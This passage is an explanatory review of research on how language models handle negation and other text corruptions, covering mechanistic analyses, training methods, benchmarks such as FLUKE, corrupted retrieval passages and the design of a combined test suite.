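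3. The hidden state at the last token shifts in a similar direction whatever the original answer was. The researchers call this direction the negation signal.
4. Some later attention heads then attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
5. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
6. Some neurons in the MLPs favour particular cities, such as "Paris".

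The second step is not specific to "the capital of", because other words in the prompt, apart from "Spain" and the negation, affected the last token just as much. Each path was patched separately, so the results support an indirect route but don't establish a single fixed sequence of steps.

The researchers tested the later steps by removing the shared direction or resetting selected components to their values from the original question. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B.

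| Intervention on the negated question | Effect reversed | Effect reversed with random components | Original answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the shared direction at layer 24 | 24.6% | | 41.8% |
| Reset five attention heads | 21.4% | 2.1% | 37.4% |
| Reset 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% | 43.6% |
| Reset both | 35.2% | 2.2% | 56.3% |

With no intervention, the original answer appeared in 4.6 percent of these cases. Removing the shared direction at the most effective layer raised this to up to 48.6 percent. The direction and the selected components clearly matter, but resetting all of them left most of the effect in place.

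It is less clear how much the neurons suppress "Madrid" and how much they promote "Paris". When the researchers doubled the change that negation causes in the 256 neurons, the original answer became almost 4,000 times less likely, and the alternative became about three times less likely. At that strength, the neurons made the alternative more likely relative to the original answer mainly by suppressing the original.

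The shared direction was also much less important outside the Gemma family. Removing it at layer 24 made the original answer return more often, with the rate rising from 1.1 to 11.6 percent in Qwen but only from 19.6 to 19.7 percent in Llama. Layer 24 wasn't the best layer for either model. On the factual questions, removing the direction at an earlier layer and throughout the answer reversed 21 percent of the effect in Llama and 5 percent in Qwen.

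All four models are open-weight and have at most 12 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't make these interventions in Luna or Sonnet 5, so they can't confirm that the same mechanism causes the similar repetition rates in those models.

### When the correction is too weak

The same mechanism is active when the model repeats its answer, but it has less effect. In Gemma 3 12B, one head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent when it didn't.

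Differences in question difficulty can't fully explain this gap. For 150 questions, the model changed its answer under some forms of negation and repeated it under others. On these questions, the head still gave more attention to the answer-bearing words when the model repeated its answer (16.2 percent) than when it changed it (8.5 percent).

The researchers then tried to strengthen the correction in 606 cases where Gemma 3 12B had repeated a correct answer. Blocking the information that five attention heads took from words such as "Spain" left 94.9 percent of the answers unchanged. Doubling the change in the neurons reduced this to 58.6 percent, and doing both reduced it to 57.6 percent. Weak correction therefore explains some of the failures, but more than half of the answers stayed the same even with these changes.

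It is also not fully clear why confident answers are harder to overturn. If the model retrieved the original answer more strongly in those cases, the paths from words such as "Spain" should support that answer more in failures than in successes. The researchers found no sign of this in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was weaker in failures.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors more to a competing process, shortcuts in late-layer attention. They gave six open-weight models 648 pairs of prompts, one with a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and one without. The models scored the right answer above the wrong one in only 45 to 58 percent of the negated prompts. Yet in at least 95 percent of the pairs, the negation shifted the scores toward the right answer.

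They then stopped attention in the later layers from carrying information to the last token from any earlier token except the first, which has no content. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 percent. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best layer for each model.

The two explanations are compatible, since a competing process could make the correction too weak. Blocking the late attention heads in the cases where Yoon and colleagues' strengthening failed would show whether that process explains those failures.

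The papers also differ on how the alternative arises. Zhou and colleagues found that attention often promotes a concept that fits the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". They found such concepts in more than 80 percent of their examples and suppression of the negated concept in more than 30 percent. "Not a gas" narrows the options much more than "not the capital of Spain", which leaves thousands of cities, so the type of question may explain part of the disagreement.

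### The comparison with people

Yoon and colleagues contrast this mechanism with accounts in which people first understand the statement without the negation and then use that understanding to work out what to exclude. In these accounts, a person thinks of Madrid and deliberately chooses another city. The model instead weakens "Madrid" and gives a default answer.

In a 1983 study by Fischler and colleagues, people's early expectations also failed to adjust to "not". As Ettinger explains, they measured the N400, a brain response that is stronger when a word is unexpected. After "A robin is not a", the N400 was weaker for "bird" than for "tree", even though a reader can go on to recognise that "bird" makes the sentence false.

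Yoon and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that later research also casts doubt on the idea that people process negation in two separate steps. They cite work suggesting that negation interacts with the context and the available alternatives while people are still working out a sentence's meaning.

The human studies also asked people only to read completed sentences or judge whether they were true, not to come up with an answer to a question like "What is not the capital of Spain?" Someone asked a series of such questions might also answer "Paris" every time until France came up. Testing people on the benchmark would show whether they have favourite answers too, and whether they drop a favourite when the question excludes it.

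Models may also differ less from people than "suppress and fall back" implies. Gemma 3 12B doesn't always fall back on its favourite answer. It changed its answer in 34.2 percent of the cases where its favourite was the original answer.

### Training a stronger correction

Since confident answers are harder to overturn, Yoon and colleagues designed a training method that pushes harder against them. They call it Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. For the first token of the answer, it takes the change that negation already makes to the model's logits and multiplies it:

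target = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

Here is an invented example:

| | Madrid | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 10 | 6 |
| Negated question | 8 | 7 |
| Training target | 4.67 | 8.67 |

The "not" moves both scores in the right direction, but "Madrid" still scores higher. ALiT uses the smallest β between 1 and 20 that puts another token ahead by as much as the original answer was ahead before. "Madrid" led by 4, so "Paris" now has to lead by 4, which requires a β of about 2.67. If "Madrid" had started at 7, the same change would have left it at 5 and "Paris" at 7. That lead of 2 would be large enough, so β would stay at 1.

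Training moves the model's predictions for the negated question towards this target. A second part of the objective penalises changes to its predictions for the original question.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA and compared ALiT with three other methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give an answer borrowed from another question of the same type. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) had applied this method to negation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches the model to prefer a borrowed answer to the original one.

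The table shows results on the five datasets not used in training. Diversity is 100 percent minus the share of the most common answer, averaged over groups of similar questions. The last column shows the average result on four general tests.

| Method | Changed the answer | New answers of the right kind | Diversity | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
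| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO mostly stopped the repetition, but more than 40 percent of the new answers were of the wrong kind. Supervised fine-tuning did slightly better than ALiT on the first two measures. ALiT's main advantage over supervised fine-tuning is that its answers are more varied. On PopQA, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning gave the same answer to about 92 percent of the questions in a typical group.

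A stock answer works unless it is the one the question excludes. In those cases, supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate of changed answers from 34.2 to 18.8 percent, while ALiT reportedly raised it to 40.2 percent. ALiT's reported rate for the remaining cases is 67.1 percent. Both ALiT figures are below its overall rates of 96.6 percent on PopQA and 85.0 percent elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile because an average of two groups can't be higher than both. The comparison may use different cases or weights, so the evidence that ALiT reduces the harm from stock answers is uncertain.

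The evaluation also covers only negations that should change the answer. A model trained with ALiT might change its answer in response to any nearby "not", including the one in "Who opened the bridge that was not damaged in the flood?" The penalty for changing the original predictions doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to questions without the added negation. This would be the opposite of the insensitivity that Chen and colleagues' training produced in BERT. Testing the trained model on questions where "not" shouldn't change the answer would show whether it had learned what the word applies to or just to change its answer whenever the word appears.

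## Applying several corruptions in one test suite

A suite that applies deletion, entity swaps and negation to the same models can detect a model that changes its answer whenever "not" appears, because some of the edits should not change the answer. Using the results to rank the corruptions by how much harm they do is much harder to justify.

### What can be compared

Comparing models under a single edit is fairly reliable if every model gets the same altered texts. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) keeps the pairs of original and altered texts constant for this reason. The result can still depend on the dataset. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) gave 23 models texts with changed vocabulary or sentence structure but the same meaning. The models' ranking hardly changed on MMLU, but on SQuAD, GPT-4.1 Nano fell from eighth to twelfth when the vocabulary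 changed.

Comparing different edits on one model is harder because the edits have to corrupt the text by the same amount. *Robust Explanations* edited 5, 10 or 20 percent of positions, both for letters and for whole words. The same percentage affects more words when it is applied to letters. If a random tenth of the letters change, about 41 percent of five-letter words contain at least one changed letter (1 − 0.9⁵).

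The correct answer also depends on the edit, so each altered text needs its own label. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports results for edits that reverse the verdict on a claim separately from results for edits that keep it. On one of its datasets, negation was the hardest for frontier models of the edits that made a true claim false, which an average over both groups could have hidden.

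### Seventeen kinds of edit on six tasks

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), published at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, is the broadest of these suites. It has 17 kinds of edit, including misspellings, changes in capitalization, passive sentences, casual style and Singaporean English. It covers entity swaps and negation, but not stop-word deletion.

GPT-4o wrote the edits, and a program discarded those that changed more of the text than expected. For four of the tasks, paid annotators then checked whether each edit was of the intended kind and left the text fluent. For most kinds of edit, 70 to 90 percent passed. Annotators who didn't know the original answer then labelled the altered text, and the researchers dropped items that people found unclear. For the other two tasks, the researchers checked the items themselves. This left about 100 altered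 items for each kind of edit in each task.

In one school maths problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on the varsity team, and the task is to find how many students are not on it. The answer is 17. GPT-4o changed "are on varsity" to "are not on varsity", which made the correct answer 7, so the altered problem needed a new label.

Otmakhova and colleagues measure what they call unrobustness (U), the share of items on which a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, with each text scored against its own answer. In the earlier example with 100 NLI items, the model went from right to wrong on 30 and from wrong to right on 2, so U would be 32 percent.

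The table shows U averaged over the models. The averages for the first four tasks cover three older fine-tuned models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) and five large language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1). The averages for the last two tasks cover only the large language models.

| Task | Negation | Names and cultural terms from other regions | Spelling | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
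| Does the last line contradict the dialogue? | 30.0 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Whom does the pronoun refer to? | 24.4 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 11.1 |
| Is the film review positive? | 19.1 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Find and classify the named entities | 7.4 | 25.8 | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 12.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Follow checkable instructions (IFEval) | 23.2 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 10.5 |

The project page for *FLUKE* illustrates how much the task matters with two of these figures, 30 percent for negation in dialogue and 7.4 percent in entity recognition. They aren't on the same scale, because each dialogue answer is either right or wrong, while U in entity recognition is the average change in F1. If a model finds all four names in a sentence and then misses one after the edit, its F1 falls from 100 to 86. An edit that did this to half the sentences would give a U of only about 7.

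The conclusion holds up better within each task. Negation had by far the largest effect in dialogue but a below-average effect in entity recognition, which makes sense because a "not" rarely affects whether "Arden" is a place. New names had the largest effect in entity recognition, but they were mostly easier for the models to recognise, so much of the 25.8 reflects improvement.

### What a high U means under negation

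When a task has only two possible answers, U is the share of items on which a model changed its answer when the correct answer stayed the same, or kept its answer when the correct answer changed. A model that never changed its answer would therefore have a U equal to the share of items whose correct answer changed. For negation, that share was 41 percent in dialogue, 49 percent for pronouns and 53 percent for film reviews, according to the annotators' labels.

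The models' U is about three quarters of what ignoring the negation completely would produce in dialogue (30.0), and a little over a third in film reviews (19.1). This comparison is approximate because a model can also reach a given U by changing answers it should have kept. Some negation edits reverse the meaning ("afraid" to "not afraid"), while others roughly preserve it ("afraid" to "not unafraid"). Publishing separate error counts for the two kinds of edit would show which mistake the models made.

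U also doesn't count cases where the model is wrong both before and after the edit, so a model that gets everything wrong has a perfect U of zero. Measuring pair consistency would show this failure.

Two edits in the pronoun task show the advantage of combining edits in one suite. Both reverse the order of two names, but turning "Billy beat Tommy" into "Tommy was beaten by Billy" keeps the meaning, while turning "Bob sued Bill" into "Bill sued Bob" reverses the roles. A model that always chose the first name would fail nearly every passive sentence, but it would do fairly well on the role swaps, with a U of about 18, because the right answer changed in 82 percent of those items.

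The role swaps and passives were much more informative together than either test would have been alone. T5 had a U of 19.4 on the role swaps and 41.1 on the passives, so it may have relied partly on the order of the names. GPT-5 had a U of 16.7 on the role swaps and 9.5 on the passives, which rules out this shortcut as its main strategy.

### Reasoning, size and fluent edits

The reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 were steadier in maths, with an average U of 1.6 and 2.0, compared with 2.7 to 5.5 for the other large models. On negated maths problems, they scored 7 and 9, compared with 15 to 18. They had no such advantage on negated instructions, where all five models scored between 22 and 24. In entity recognition, the reasoning models did worse overall, scoring 9.3 and 13.0, compared with 6.4 to 7.5 for the others.

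Random variation may explain part of that last result. The researchers ran GPT-5 and R1 at a temperature of 1, which makes word choice random, and the other large models at 0. A model that gets each item right nine times out of ten will switch between right and wrong on 18 percent of items when it answers the same unaltered text twice (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In entity recognition, R1's U was at least 8.2 for every kind of edit, while Llama's was as low as 1.0. Random variation would produce a minimum like R1's, but the paper doesn't report a repeat run on unaltered text that could confirm this explanation.

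Telling GPT-5 which kind of edit to expect didn't help consistently either. Its U on negation fell by 5 points for instructions but rose by 4 for maths.

Otmakhova and colleagues tested the effect of model size only on maths, using three versions of Llama 3.1. The average U fell from 10.8 with 8 billion parameters to 4.2 with 70 billion, then rose to 5.5 with 405 billion. For negation, the figures were 22, 17 and 18. The paper concludes that size helps only with superficial edits, but its figures don't quite support this. Between the smallest and largest models, U also fell from 16 to 6 for casual style and from 12 to 5 for replaced words. With about 100 items per edit, the intervals for negation are wide enough that size may have helped there too.

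The paper also reports that fluent edits are more disruptive than letter-level noise. Averaged over the six tasks, U was about 10 for passive sentences, 9.6 for Singaporean English and 8.7 for casual style, compared with 6.0 for capitals, 4.2 for punctuation and 4.0 for spelling. The summary table shows lower figures for the letter-level edits because its averages for them leave out the three tasks where capitals mattered most.

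The gap may reflect the amount of editing more than fluency. Rewriting a sentence in another dialect can change most of its words, while a spelling edit changes a letter or two. A harmless edit of similar size would help separate these explanations. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses such placebo edits to estimate how much a measurement moves when nothing important changes. In one of its datasets, the placebos were smaller than the edits they were meant to match, which weakens the control.

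### Missing text and changed instructions in coding problems

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, set deletion against a change of meaning. They took 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and altered each in three ways, up to ten times in succession:

- They deleted 10 percent of the remaining words at each step.
- They had Claude Sonnet 4 replace a common term with obscure jargon, such as "characters" with "phonemes".
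- They had it change one decisive word, such as "maximum" to "minimum".

They then ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problem. Passing after a deletion is usually a success because the model has still solved the intended problem, but passing after a decisive word changes suggests that the model ignored the new instruction.

The prompt also contained the name of the function to write, which often reveals what the function should do. The researchers therefore ran each test once with the original name and once with the neutral name "solved".

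| Edit | Passed the original tests, name visible | Passed, name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 85% | 65% |
| Term replaced by jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Decisive word changed | 46% | 34% |

A program that looked up a stored solution for each function name would pass every deletion test as long as the names were visible, so the deletion score alone would make it look extremely robust. But it would still give the old solution whenever an instruction was changed. The two tests together show whether a model copes with missing text by working out the problem or by recalling it. Recall is possible because LeetCode's problems are public, and a model may have seen many of them in training.

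Hiding the name lowered the pass rate by 20 points when words were deleted and by 12 points when a word was changed. The models evidently relied on the name when words were missing. It is less clear that hiding the name made them read the changed word more carefully, since their pass rates fell under all three edits.

A visible function name can also contradict the new instruction. If the task is now to find the smallest sum but the function is still called "maxSubArray", the prompt gives conflicting instructions, as it does after a partial entity swap. This makes it easier to defend a model's choice to keep the old solution.

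Ismailov and Asanova count a failure on the original tests as a sign that the model adapted, which gives an adaptation rate of 54 percent when words are changed and the name is visible. This rate is probably too high, because the models failed between 8 and 15 percent of the problems before any edit, and broken code fails the tests too. Only tests written for the changed problem could show that a model solved it.

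The jargon results are even harder to interpret. One problem asks for the number of segments in a text and defines a segment as an unbroken run of "non-space characters". If "glyphs" replaces "characters", counting the stretches between spaces still gives the right answer in practice, so a model that keeps its old program hasn't necessarily missed anything.

The paper also overstates how much of the prompt was deleted. It reports that the models still passed after losing 90 percent of the prompt, but deleting a tenth of the remaining words ten times removes only about 65 percent of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Code and punctuation stayed in place. Only the three models without a reasoning mode were tested on deletion, so the test provides no evidence about reasoning models. On the other two edits, with the name hidden, reasoning versions kept the original solution slightly more often than their counterparts,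 but the difference was statistically significant only for jargon.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests a model on two edited versions of each maths problem that it has already answered correctly. One version alters a single number, so the answer should change, and the other paraphrases the problem, so the answer should stay the same.

### Requested and applied dose in practice

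Fasolino's experiment on retrieved passages shows why a ranking of corruptions can be unreliable even when a program is set to apply the same amount of each. For every question, a search program supplied three passages to Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on a small computer. The model had instructions to answer only from those passages. One rule altered the passages by swapping entities, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid. Another changed numbers, and a third inserted negations, so that Barack Obama "was never the 44th President".

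The table shows how often each rule altered as many passages as Fasolino requested.

| Rule | 1 requested | 2 requested | 3 requested | Average altered when 3 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | 52% | 40% | 29% | 1.59 |
| Number swap | 41% | 18% | 6% | 1.31 |
| Negation | 57% | 44% | 37% | 1.92 |

Most passages contained a verb such as "was" that could be negated, but many contained no number to change. So comparing the rules at "three passages" would have meant comparing an average of 1.9 negated passages with an average of 1.3 passages containing a false number.

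Fasolino therefore sorted the runs by how many passages the program had altered. The fooled rate again covers only answers that were correct before the corruption.

| Passages altered | Fooled rate | 95% interval | Declined to answer | Repeated a false value | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0–1.3% | 31.3% | 0.0% | 418 |
| 1 | 35.7% | 25.0–47.6% | 34.8% | 10.8% | 511 |
| 2 | 54.0% | 40.1–66.5% | 46.0% | 23.5% | 289 |
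| 3 | 72.0% | 51.5–92.0% | 62.9% | 15.2% | 105 |

The top row contains runs in which a rule had nothing to edit. There is a clear rise across the other rows, but its exact shape is uncertain because each row mixes questions and rules differently. Of the runs with three altered passages, about half came from negation and fewer than a tenth from number swaps.

"Fooled" is also misleading for many of these cases. With three altered passages, the model declined to answer in 62.9 percent of runs and repeated a false value in only 15.2 percent. When the model declines, it fails to give a correct answer, but that is much less dangerous than asserting that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid.

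An earlier version of the study ranked entity swaps as the most harmful rule and negation as the least, but Fasolino withdrew the ranking. In the new data, the fooled rates were 40.1 percent for entity swaps, 37.4 percent for number swaps and 26.6 percent for negation, but there were so few questions that any difference between two rules could be due to chance. The rules also altered different numbers of passages. This can't explain why negation looked weakest, since negation altered the most, but it prevents a fair measurement of the gap. Only five questions had all three passages altered in both the entity-swap and negation tests, and none did in both the entity-swap and number-swap tests.

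The rules did differ in how often the model repeated the false information. It repeated swapped names and numbers in 15.2 percent of runs each, but inserted negations in only 1.1 percent. A false city is easy to find in an answer, but the negation figure is a lower bound because the scorer looked for an explicit negation word and could miss answers that expressed the false claim in another way.

Fasolino's controls also show how much the prompt affected the results. Without any passages, the model answered 83.7 percent of the questions correctly. With intact passages, accuracy fell to 77.6 percent because the search sometimes missed the relevant ones. With three irrelevant passages, the model always declined to answer, even though it could answer most of the questions without passages. It followed the instruction to use only the passages, so these fooled rates may not apply to a prompt that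 lets the model weigh the text against what it learned in training.

These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and 37 distinct questions, so the percentages are weak evidence about other systems. The lesson about dose applies much more widely, and larger studies don't always account for it. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) ran 52,500 tests on five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, with four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3 percent without documents, 98.6 percent with intact ones and 27 percent with documents that gave a false answer.

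As expected, documents that asserted a wrong answer did much more harm than documents that were merely less useful. But the severity levels come from telling the model that wrote the corruptions to make them "subtle", "moderate" or "obvious". A moderate number error and a moderate contradiction may not be equally severe, so the levels can't put different types of corruption on a common scale.

### A combined test on 100 passages

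A small invented dataset can avoid most of these problems. Each passage has this form:

> Mayors Lind and Berg both came to Arden in 1987, but only Lind opened the bridge. The speech was short.

The question is "According to the passage, which mayor opened the bridge, Lind or Berg?" Each edit below affects one word.

| Edit | Altered part | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "the" | "only one of them opened bridge" | Lind |
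| Rename the town | "both came to Corley" | Lind |
| Add "not" elsewhere | "The speech was not short." | Lind |
| Swap the answer | "It was Berg." | Berg |
| Add "not" to the answer | "It was not Lind." | Berg |

The suite includes one swap that should change the answer and one that shouldn't, and the same is true of negation. It is also true of deletion, because deleting "not" from the last version restores the original passage. Deleting every stop word belongs in a separate test because it would remove far more than one word, including any "not".

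The researcher can then proceed as follows:

1. Write 120 such passages with invented names. In half of them, make the mayor named first the right answer, so that always choosing the first name earns no advantage.
2. Create the five altered versions and save them, so that every model receives identical texts. Compare each version with its original to confirm that exactly one word differs. Suppose the program fails to make all five edits in 12 passages, which the researcher then drops.
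3. Show every version, including the original, to three people. Nobody sees two versions of the same passage, and everyone can answer "can't tell". Suppose most readers disagree with the intended answer to some version of 8 more passages. Dropping these leaves 100 passages and 600 texts.
4. Run each model on the original twice, as a zero-dose control, and once on every altered version.
5. Score each text against its own answer and keep the result for every passage.

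Keeping the individual results matters because opposite changes can cancel out in the overall score. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes software that applies one repeatable edit at a time. In one test, replacing words with easily confused ones changed about fifty of each model's answers but left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

Suppose two models each get 90 of the 100 original passages right. The next table shows how many passages each model gets right in both the original and the altered version.

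| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 89 | 89 |
| "The" deleted | 88 | 86 |
| Town renamed | 88 | 85 |
| "Not" added elsewhere | 87 | 52 |
| Answer swapped | 80 | 84 |
| "Not" added to the answer | 30 | 82 |

The two models have similar averages over the five edits, 75 and 78, but opposite faults. Model A usually ignores a "not" that should change its answer, while model B often changes its answer because of a "not" in an unrelated sentence. A test that only added a "not" that should change the answer would make B look far better than it is. If the researcher requires a correct answer to the original and to both versions with "not", A gets 29 passages right and B gets 47.

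Deleting "the" barely affects model A. It loses 2 of its 90 correct answers, compared with 1 on a second run on the original text.

A's results also allow a fair comparison between a swap and a negation, because both edits change one word in the same sentence and make "Berg" the right answer. Suppose that, of the 90 passages A first got right, it gets 52 right after the swap but not the negation, and 2 right after the negation but not the swap. A paired test would find this difference highly significant. Since A usually gives the new answer after a swap, its trouble with negation isn't due to a general tendency to keep its original answer.

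The difficulty could still be elimination, though. After the swap, A can copy "Berg" from the sentence, but after the negation it has to rule out Lind and choose the other mayor. The researcher can check this by replacing "It was Lind" with "Lind only watched", which requires the same step without a "not". If A gets 76 passages right in this version, elimination isn't the main difficulty.

Measuring how the number of altered passages affects the model's answers requires a larger design. Suppose the researcher gives the model three passages that each name the mayor, then alters one, two or all three. An entity rule can alter all three passages for 60 of 100 questions and a negation rule for 70, but only 45 questions allow both. The comparison should use those 45 and alter the same passages under each rule. When only one or two are altered, the passages contradict each other, so the model must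 also be allowed to answer that they disagree. With 45 questions, a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the researcher would need to write more passages that both rules can alter before ranking the two corruptions.
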